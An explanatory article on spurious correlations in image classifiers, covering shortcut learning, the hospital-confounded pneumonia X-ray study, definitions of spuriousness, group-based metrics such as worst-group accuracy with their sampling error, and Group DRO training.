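# Spurious correlations in image classifiers: measuring them with group-labelled test sets and frozen pretrained features

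## Image classifiers, pretrained backbones and misleading cues

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Developers collect pictures with known labels and adjust the parameters of a neural network, often many millions of numbers, until its outputs match the labels. The resulting classifier can rely on any cue that helps predict the label, even one unrelated to what the label means. A spurious correlation is, roughly, a link between the label and an unrelated cue that holds in the training pictures but may not hold where people use the classifier.

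Cows and camels are the standard example of a spurious correlation. Suppose a collection has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. The animal's body is the core feature, meaning the part of the image that defines the label. The ground is the spurious cue. A classifier that ignores the animal and returns "cow" for green ground and "camel" for beige ground gets 900 of the 1,000 photographs right, but it gets every cow on a beach wrong, however clear the picture.

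Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) presented this case as a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, but it has some basis in fact. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through a commercial tagging service. For the cow in a pasture, the top tag was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five tags included water, beach and "no person" but no animal. The service tagged the third cow, also by the sea, as "mammal" but not "cow". Later papers sometimes overstate what was done. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for example, credits Beery and colleagues with training a network to tell cows from camels, which they did not do.

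Researchers trained a classifier on pictures from ten camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, and tested it on 15 kinds of animal. It mislabelled 19% of new pictures from those ten locations and 41% of pictures from nine other locations in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%. The rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations, so the scenery around the animal cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera angle also change with location.

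Backgrounds alone carry a good deal of information about the label. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), networks trained only on backgrounds reached about 40 to 50% accuracy on ordinary photographs of nine object classes, where guessing would give 11%.

### Why the usual test misses the fault

Developers normally shuffle their labelled images and split them into three sets. They fit the network's parameters on the training set and use the validation set to make other choices, such as when to stop training. They hold back the test set until the end, then use the classifier's accuracy on it to estimate how well it will do on new images.

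The fitting itself nearly always follows empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means choosing the parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training images as small as possible:

$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x_i is an image, y_i its label and f_θ the network. The loss ℓ measures how bad one prediction is, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The formula does not distinguish the animal from the ground. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that training supplies images and labels but no explanation of what makes something a member of its class. Every photograph also counts equally, so the 100 with unusual ground carry only a tenth of the weight.

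A test set split at random from the same images as the training set contains the same spurious correlations. The rule that goes by the ground scores about 90% on it, and a bigger test set only makes that estimate more precise. A rule that goes by the animal's shape but errs on 12% of pictures would score lower, at 88%. This test does catch overfitting, because a network that has memorized its training images does badly on new ones, but it misses the ground rule, which does equally well on both.

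Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a toy example in which a small network relied entirely on a misleading cue. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned position. Shape would also have fitted the training data, as would a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Test images with the original layout can't show which of these rules a network has learned.

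The fault is a little easier to detect with the cow collection, because a tenth of its test pictures show the unusual pairing. The overall average hides the results on these pictures, but scoring each combination of animal and ground separately could expose the fault if someone recorded the ground in each picture.

Shuffling also discards information that developers often had about where their data came from. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original data came from different groups of writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed the groups so that the training and test sets would have a similar make-up. Training on one group and evaluating on another would have been a harder test. Beery and colleagues used this kind of test when they held out whole camera locations.

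### Backbones and last layers

Most modern classifiers have a simple structure at the top. The backbone, which is everything before the last layer, turns an image x into a feature vector h = φ(x), a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. The last layer then computes one score per label,

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k,$$

and the label with the highest score is the prediction. This layer is linear: it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It can give a feature more or less influence, but it cannot recover something that the backbone failed to encode. If the features describe both the animal's body and the grass, a new set of weights may be enough to repair a cow classifier. If they describe only the grass, no choice of weights will do it.

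Few projects have enough labelled images to train a backbone from scratch, so most start with one that someone else has trained on a large, general image collection. This earlier training is called pretraining, and there are three common kinds.

Supervised pretraining uses labelled images, usually from ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Developers train an ordinary classifier on them, discard the last layer and keep the rest.

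Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels. Developers alter one image in two ways, such as by cropping it or changing its colours, and train the network to produce matching features for both versions. Meta trained DINOv2, a widely used backbone, on 142 million images in roughly this way.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors with the same number of dimensions. Training used batches of N = 32,768 pairs. For each batch, it raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowered it for the N² − N mismatched ones.

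The three kinds of backbone now have nearly the same ordinary accuracy. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained linear classifiers on frozen features and got 88.4% on ImageNet with their self-supervised backbone and 89.3% with the best image-text one. The best supervised figure they list is 89.5%, but it comes from another study with a slightly different protocol. Differences this small are weak evidence about which cues the features contain.

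There are also three usual ways to put a backbone to work on a new task.

A linear probe keeps the backbone's weights fixed and trains only a linear classifier on the feature vectors it produces, so each image passes through the backbone just once. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) follows a typical protocol, rescaling every feature by its mean and standard deviation in the training set and then fitting a single linear layer. Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi (2026), in *How many labels do you need?*, used a version of DINOv2 with 768 features to decide whether an underwater picture contained fish. With two labels, a linear classifier needs 2 × 768 weights and 2 constants, or 1,538 trained parameters, compared with about 86 million frozen ones in the backbone.

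Fine-tuning continues training on the new task with all the weights free to move, backbone included.

Zero-shot classification uses no training on the new task. With CLIP, the user writes a short text for each label, such as "A photo of a cow.", and the model predicts the label whose text vector is closest to the image vector. Radford and colleagues note that this is also a linear last layer, with weights w_k produced by the text encoder. Zero-shot CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images, about as accurate as the original ResNet-50, a standard supervised network. Its accuracy depends on how well the pretraining captions covered the subject. In the marine study, zero-shot CLIP had a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 0.58 on a collection of 20 mostly familiar sea animals and 0.15 on corals and other seabed classes.

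*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on frozen features, using ten datasets in which some test images differ from the training images. Across these datasets, fine-tuning was 2% more accurate on familiar data and 7% less accurate on the changed data. The paper's explanation is that the last layer starts out untrained, and while it learns, the backbone shifts to suit it, which distorts good general features. Fitting the probe first and then fine-tuning did better than either method alone.

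That result assumes the pretrained features are good, since a frozen backbone keeps any weaknesses it already has. Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi trained on 19 of 20 reef sites and tested on the one left out, repeating this for every site. They scored with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every class equal weight. The frozen DINOv2 probe averaged 0.70 and the best fine-tuned network, pretrained on ImageNet labels, averaged 0.67, a gap well within chance. But for the two ImageNet backbones, fine-tuning scored higher than the frozen probe, by 0.67 to 0.57 and 0.63 to 0.56.

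### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

The best-known real failure of this kind predates most of these backbones. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet with X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing.

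They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives 0.5. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The high figure is due in large part to a difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so most positive cases came from Mount Sinai and most negative cases from NIH. A rule that simply ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image had an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, where that rule cannot distinguish between images, the jointly trained network had AUCs of only 0.805 and 0.733, no real improvement on networks trained on one hospital alone.

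Hospital identity was also easy to detect from the pixels. A separate network identified the source correctly for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps of its decisions highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. These heatmaps came from the network that identified hospitals, not from one that detected pneumonia, but retellings focus on the token, and Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that pneumonia networks rely on it. Covering the corners would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

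The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied how pneumonia cases were split between two hospitals. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at about 5%.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
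| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the internal score was, while the Indiana score was lower in every unequal set. The Indiana figures are uncertain, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap. The hospitals also differed in their patients and in how readily a report counted as positive. In the main comparison, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana score of the three, 0.815 against 0.756 and 0.725. The study's best-supported finding is that the internal test overstated how well the network could recognize pneumonia.

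Newer systems still have this problem. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models with strong internal AUCs lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) at outside sites. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that a single component was responsible for attention to text stamped in the corner of chest X-rays, a pattern that appeared in two datasets and three network designs. *RoentMod* showed, using synthetically edited X-rays, that large pretrained models were using signs of one disease as a shortcut for detecting another, and that adding the edited images to training removed the shortcut.

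Testing at another hospital will not catch every misleading cue. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) examined how a general model for images and text separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the top concepts was wiring, such as pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which doctors in every hospital attach to patients they already believe to be ill. Zech and colleagues had earlier raised the same worry about chest tubes, which are used to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube could do well at many hospitals and still miss a patient in the emergency department who does not have a tube yet.

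## When a correlation counts as spurious

Researchers agree that a classifier should not recognize cows by the grass, but they give different reasons, and in harder cases those reasons lead to different conclusions about whether a correlation is spurious. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, sorted 287 machine-learning papers by the reasons they gave. The most common reason, given in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails on new data. In 104 papers the reason was that the correlation is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it does harm, and in 53 that a person would not use it. Only 12 papers relied on causation, the standard test in statistics. A paper could count under more than one reason, and the figures are approximate because sorting the papers took some judgement.

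### The competing definitions

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other, either because it is a coincidence or because a third variable drives both. In Bell and Wang's example, the moon's phase affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated, but changing the tide would not change the light. A few machine-learning papers use this definition. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) applies it to images, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it. In medicine, *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) advises developers to flag variables that are unlikely to cause an outcome but accompany it because of hospital routine.

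For images, the causal definition depends on the assumed direction of causation. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) treats the label as a cause of the image. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* instead treats a bird's characteristics as a cause of both its label and its habitat. If only causes of the label were acceptable cues, the first paper's assumption would rule out a cow's horns as well as the grass around it.

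Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. They suggest comparing data from several sources. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture and 90% in another's, the link between cows and green is unstable, so a classifier should discard it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies the same idea to text by building training sets in which the misleading correlation differs in strength. An unstable cue can still be useful. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows that a classifier can adjust its use of such a cue to a new setting without new labels, provided that the stable and unstable features are independent given the label.

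Other researchers define spuriousness by relevance. *Navigating Shortcuts* calls a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) informally describes a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". Some papers use human perception as the standard of relevance, but Bell and Wang point out that developers often want a system to outperform people or avoid human biases.

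"Harm" also has two meanings in this literature. Bell and Wang use it to mean harm to people, as when Amazon's recruitment tool marked down women's résumés. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) calls a cue harmful if it is enough to trigger a label when the object is absent, as when a classifier labels a picture of a bird feeder "hummingbird". *Spawrious* (2023) uses the word the same way. Mistakes of this kind make the classifier less accurate but may not hurt anyone.

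A model does not necessarily rely on a spurious correlation in its training data. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) note in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that a network limited to greyscale images cannot use a colour cue, however strongly it correlates with the label. *UNMASK* (2026) first looks for any attribute a that changes the probability of a label y in the training data, so that P(y | a) ≠ P(y), and then tests whether the model relies on it.

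When a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, it has learned a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the training data and on test data from the same distribution but fails on data that differ systematically.

### Four hard cases

The definitions give different answers for the following cases.

| Case | No causal link | Will not hold in use | Irrelevant to the task | Harms somebody |
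|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water behind a waterbird | Spurious | Only if the setting changes | Spurious if the task is to recognize the bird itself | Rarely |
| Night light as a sign of the tide | Spurious | Not spurious | Depends on the task | No |
| Scanner type within one hospital | Spurious | Not until the scanners or patients change | Spurious | Possibly, through missed cases |
| Gender as a sign of blond hair | Unclear | Depends on whose photographs | Spurious | Probably little |

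Birds near water really are more likely to be waterbirds. *Navigating Shortcuts* calls this a world-induced correlation, unlike a sampling-induced one, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. Under the causal definition, the background is still spurious, because a lake does not turn a landbird into a waterbird. But a birdwatching app whose users visit the same lakes and woods as the original photographers would be more accurate if it used the background. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that people also use context, reacting faster to objects in expected surroundings, though missing context harms their judgement much less than a network's.

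A correlation can be non-causal and still reliable, as in the tide example, where Bell and Wang expect a model that predicts tides from night light to do reasonably well. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, found that models using every available feature were more accurate in new domains than models restricted to causes in all 16 of their prediction tasks on tabular data. In the diabetes task, for example, they classed education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect.

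Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the supposed causes in these datasets had an unstable relationship with the outcome, while many other features had a stable one. In a simulation where the non-causal relationships reversed between training and testing, however, the causal model performed better. The tasks did not involve images, but the two papers together give good reason not to equate "non-causal" with "unreliable".

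The hospital case comes from the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. They found that a network could tell whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Scanner type therefore predicts disease within this hospital, and will continue to until the equipment or the mix of patients changes. The correlation is not yet spurious by the instability definition, but scanner type is not a sign of disease in the lungs, and the doctor already knows which department the patient is in.

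In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, women make up 95% of the people recorded as blond, and classifiers trained to detect blond hair tend to use gender as well. Hair colour is visible in the hair, so gender is irrelevant to the task. But gender may still influence hair colour through custom, if more women than men dye their hair blond. The correlation may also hold well in other celebrity photographs. Bell and Wang think researchers object to it because gender is a sensitive attribute, although this particular use is unlikely to do much harm.

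An image generator may respond to "CEO" with pictures of men. This correlation is stable, because most chief executives of large American companies are men, but reproducing it can still do harm by reinforcing a stereotype.

### Does spuriousness depend on the intended use?

Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious usually depends on what the developer or user wants as well as on the data. The other papers support their argument.

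1. Training data do not single out one rule. Infinitely many functions can fit the same training set perfectly, and the stars and moons already allowed three simple rules.
2. Choosing among these rules therefore takes some view of what the classifier is for.
3. A correlation can be wanted for one purpose and unwanted for another. *Navigating Shortcuts* points out that if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's body would be the spurious one.
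4. Asking for a rule that works everywhere does not avoid the choice, because for any correlation there is some possible test set in which it fails. Somebody must decide which test sets matter, such as photographs from another city or from another continent.

The same correlation can therefore be spurious for one use and legitimate for another. Bell and Wang give the example of an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding a tench, a freshwater fish. ImageNet has a class for tench but none for anglers, so the person counts as background, even though the photographer probably saw the person as the subject.

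The argument is convincing about relevance, since it shows that a developer needs more than causal facts to decide which cues to remove. But it does not refute the causal definition, because whether the tide affects the light does not depend on anyone's purpose. The choice of cues is also not arbitrary, because once the purpose is to find pneumonia in undiagnosed patients, scanner type is a poor cue whatever the developer believes.

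One might object that if spuriousness depends on who is judging, a benchmark measures nothing factual, and a high score shows only that a model's predictions match the preferences of the people who built the test.

The reply is that a benchmark fixes those preferences first. After its makers have named the label, the cue and the intended use, it is a matter of fact how well a model performs when label and cue disagree. Veitch and colleagues make this precise. Let Z be the named cue, and let X(z) be the image as it would have been if the cue had taken the value z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

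$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

Developers cannot check invariance directly, because nobody can photograph the same cow at the same moment on both grass and sand. But if the label Y and the cue Z both shape the image, an invariant classifier's output f(X) must be independent of Z given Y, which developers can check in ordinary data. For example, cows on sand should receive the same spread of scores as cows on grass. A classifier that fails this test is not invariant, though passing does not prove that it is. If the input instead causes the label, as when the text of a product review determines how many readers find it helpful, a different test may apply.

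This answers the objection for measurement, but a benchmark's choices may still not suit a particular user. Bell and colleagues argue that results depend on how strongly the cue and label are correlated, how easily the model learns the cue, and how easily it learns the label. They advise practitioners to choose methods using the benchmark most similar to their problem in these respects.

### How spurious correlations differ from other data problems

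Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate several data problems with one formula. They describe an image x by its core features x_core and an attribute a, such as the ground. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The first factor is the evidence from the animal, the second is the extra evidence from the ground, and the third is how common the label is. A spurious correlation raises the second factor well above 1 for some pairs in training. In the test data, the ground adds no evidence, so the factor is 1.

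In the cow and camel collection, 90% of the pictures of each animal show it on its usual ground. If the animal is too blurred to make out, seeing grass raises the probability of "cow" from 0.5 to 0.9, a factor of 1.8. If the animal's body determined the label in every picture, the factor would be 1, because the ground would add no information.

Class imbalance acts through the third factor. Suppose there are 900 cows and 100 camels, with half of each on grass. The ground then carries no information about the label, but a classifier will lean towards "cow" on any ground. Yang and colleagues find both problems in CelebA.

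An attribute value can also be missing from training. If no training picture contains snow, a classifier may do badly on snowy scenes, but not because it learned a false link between snow and a label. If instead every cow in training is on grass and every camel is on sand, the cue correlates perfectly with the label. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a later version of the survey by Ye and colleagues, defines spurious correlations in terms of attributes that occur with more than one label, which would exclude this case. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious. The objection seems right, since position was a spurious cue in the stars-and-moons example even though it predicted the label perfectly.

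Label noise means that some of the recorded labels are wrong. Random errors do not create a spurious correlation, but mislabelled images can be hard to tell apart from real exceptions to one. If 2% of the labels in the balanced cow collection are flipped, 9 of the 450 cows on grass are labelled as camels, and 49 of the 50 real camels on grass keep their label. About 16% of the 58 images labelled as camels on grass are then cows.

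Labelling errors that follow a pattern are worse, because they can create a correlation. At Mount Sinai, the labelling software marked an X-ray as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other hospitals. Zech and colleagues think this may have contributed to the large difference in recorded pneumonia rates between hospitals.

Spurious correlations can arise from confounding, selection or chance. Confounding, in the statistical sense, means that a third variable influences both of the variables under study. In an example of selection from Veitch and colleagues, a collection includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If horror films attract that many only when they are excellent, genre will predict rating within the collection. Some machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the misleading cue itself, which *Navigating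 Shortcuts* advises against. In the pneumonia study, the hospital is the confounder, and the metal token in the corner of the X-ray is a possible spurious cue.

*Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) describes a standard statistical check for confounding, which is to split the data into subsets where the suspected factor is constant and see whether the correlation persists in each. This works only for factors recorded during data collection.

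## Groups and worst-group accuracy

If each test image is annotated with the suspected cue, developers can split the test set by both label and cue and score each part separately. A group, written g = (y, z), is the set of images with label y and cue value z. In Waterbirds, a common benchmark of bird photographs placed on new backgrounds, two labels and two backgrounds give four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

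### Four accuracy measures

Let n_g be the number of test images in group g. The accuracy in that group is

$$A_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. With m groups and n images in all, the four usual measures are

$$A_{\text{average}} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} A_g, \qquad A_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_g A_g,$$

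$$A_{\text{worst group}} = \min_g A_g, \qquad A_{\text{worst class}} = \min_y \frac{\sum_z n_{(y,z)} A_{(y,z)}}{\sum_z n_{(y,z)}}.$$

Average accuracy weights every image equally, so large groups dominate it, while group-balanced accuracy weights every group equally. Worst-class accuracy pools all images with the same label, so it can be computed without cue annotations.

The names for these measures vary between papers. Yang and colleagues call the group-balanced measure "adjusted accuracy" and use "balanced accuracy" for an average over labels. "Average accuracy" also has two meanings. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) weight each group by its share of the training data, because the Waterbirds test set contains far more minority images than the training set. Their ERM network averages 97.3%. Yang and colleagues weight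 every test image equally and get 84.1% for ERM. The two networks also differ in training, but much of the gap probably comes from the weighting.

### What the balanced measure assumes

Group-balanced accuracy predicts how often a classifier will be right in use if two assumptions hold:

1. Every pair of label and cue value is equally likely.
2. Images within each group look as they did in training.

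The first is rarely realistic, since waterbirds in a forest seldom make up a quarter of a birdwatcher's pictures. Worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on it. If group g makes up a share q_g of the images in use and the classifier's accuracy on that group is A_g, overall accuracy is the sum of q_g A_g. This is a weighted average, so it can't be lower than the smallest A_g. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on overall accuracy for every possible mix of the groups.

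That floor still depends on the second assumption. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, argue that this assumption often fails for minority groups, because a few dozen images may not represent a group's variety. The 56 training images of waterbirds on land might include too few gulls, for instance. When they changed only the split, so that the minority groups differed between training and testing, existing robust methods did badly. Their method allows each group's features to shift by an amount proportional to 1/√n_g, so the smallest groups are allowed the largest shift.

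### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 500 photographs of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds, with 95% of each on the usual background. Each type of bird then forms a group of 475 images on its usual background and a group of 25 on the other. As in the cow and camel example, one classifier uses only the background, and another uses only the animal's shape and is 88% accurate in every group.

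| Measure | Background classifier | Shape classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average, test set like the training set | 95% | 88% |
| Worst class, test set like the training set | 95% | 88% |
| Group-balanced | 50% | 88% |
| Worst group | 0% | 88% |

Average accuracy again ranks the wrong classifier higher, and so does worst-class accuracy, because the same large majority of images with each label have the usual background. The background classifier's group-balanced score of 50% shows that something is wrong but not what, since random guessing would score the same. The accuracy on each group distinguishes the two, because random guessing gets about half of every group right, while the background classifier gets two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong.

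Trained networks can come close to this extreme. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports ERM classifiers with a group-balanced accuracy of about 50% and a worst-group accuracy of almost 0%. The failure is usually milder. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM networks, for example, had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA's blond-hair task.

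Comparing scores between groups with the same label, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, gives better evidence of whether a classifier relies on the cue than a low score in one group does. That group may be hard for some other reason, such as a rare label.

### How precise is a worst-group score?

A worst-group score often rests on few images. If a group's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

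$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_g}}.$$

*Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the group sizes for Waterbirds and CelebA. The smallest Waterbirds test groups, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, have 642 images each. At a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error for each group is 1.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 2.3 points either way. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 images in each of these groups, which raises the standard error to 2.6 points. CelebA's test set has 19,962 images but only 180 of blond men, so the standard error for that group is 2.2 points at 90% accuracy and 3.7 points at 50%.

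Balancing the Waterbirds test set makes the estimate of worst-group accuracy much more precise. If its 5,794 images followed the training proportions, only about 68 would show waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 90% on that group would have a standard error of 3.6 percentage points.

Many papers report the spread in worst-group accuracy over several training runs, which leaves out the sampling error from having few test images in the group. Yang and colleagues, for example, report 89.7% ± 0.2 over three runs for a method that reweights the CelebA groups by size, but all three runs used the same test images. If the worst group was the 180 blond men, as is usual on CelebA, the sampling error is about 2.3 points, and a single photograph changes the score by more than half a point.

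Worst-group accuracy also has a systematic error, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. The minimum can never exceed the measured score of the group that is truly worst, and it falls below that score whenever another group happens to do even worse on its test images. Writing Â_g for the measured accuracy,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g \hat{A}_g\big] \le \min_g A_g.$$

If a classifier has a true accuracy of 90% in each of four groups, its lowest measured group accuracy will average about 88.8% with 642 test images per group and about 87.7% with 180. This underestimate nearly disappears when one group is far behind the others, because that group then has the lowest score every time. It is largest when all groups do equally well, which is the aim of robust training, so worst-group accuracy slightly understates how well such training works.

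Measured differences between groups exaggerate the true differences more when there are more groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied six common summaries of these differences, such as the best score minus the worst. They simulated about 5,000 people divided into as many as 150 groups, and all six summaries exaggerated the differences. In one of their scenarios, all 100 groups of 50 people have a true accuracy of 80%, but the lowest measured accuracy would average about 65%.

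The standard method of computing intervals by resampling the test data does not solve this. In the same scenario, uncorrected 95% intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value in 1,000 trials. When Lum and colleagues subtracted the variance due to sampling and the extra variance due to resampling, 99.7% of the intervals contained the true value. Their correction applies to the variance, not the minimum. To estimate the minimum, a developer can identify the worst group on validation images and report its accuracy on separate test images. This removes the downward bias in that group's score, although the group chosen may not be the true worst group.

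### Group DRO: training on the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues also used worst-group performance as a training goal, in a method called group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO). Where ERM minimizes the overall average loss, Group DRO minimizes the average loss in whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big),$$

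where n_g now counts training images. An earlier algorithm switched to the worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable under some settings. Theirs gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and changes the weights gradually. In its simplest form, each step works as follows:

1. Pick a group g at random, draw an image from it and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size, and divide all the weights by their new sum.
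3. Update the network in proportion to the group's weight: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ.

Suppose four groups each start with a weight of 0.25 and the chosen group has a loss of 2. With η_q = 0.5, its weight grows by a factor of e, about 2.72. After normalizing the weights to sum to 1, the chosen group has a weight of 0.475 and the others have 0.175 each. Step sizes in practice are much smaller, and Yang and colleagues use 0.01 by default. A group with persistently high loss gains weight until the network improves on it. Training requires a group label for every image, but the trained classifier predicts from the image alone.

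The objective alone was not enough. Sagawa and colleagues compared worst-group test accuracy under ordinary training and under two forms of regularization, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. One was a much stronger penalty on large weights, and the other was stopping training after a single pass through the data.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
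|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Under ordinary training, ERM and Group DRO both fitted almost every training image, including those in the smallest groups. The loss was then close to zero in every group, so Group DRO had no high-loss group to prioritize. The network had memorized the rare images without learning anything that carried over to new ones. Once regularization made a perfect fit impossible, some training errors were unavoidable. ERM concentrated them in the small groups, where they added little to the average loss, but Group DRO did not. This explanation fits the CelebA results, but it does not account for Group DRO's 17-point lead on Waterbirds without extra regularization.

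Sagawa and colleagues used penalty coefficients of 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, far above the usual 0.0001. Even then, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest group. They therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss to give small groups more weight in training, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is chosen on validation data. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

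Drawing every group equally often during training is a strong alternative to Group DRO. In a wider search over settings, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO. If we treat the measurements as independent, these differences are about 2.0 and 1.5 standard errors, which is modest evidence that Group DRO is better on images. Both methods clearly beat ERM, which scored 63.7% and 47.8%.

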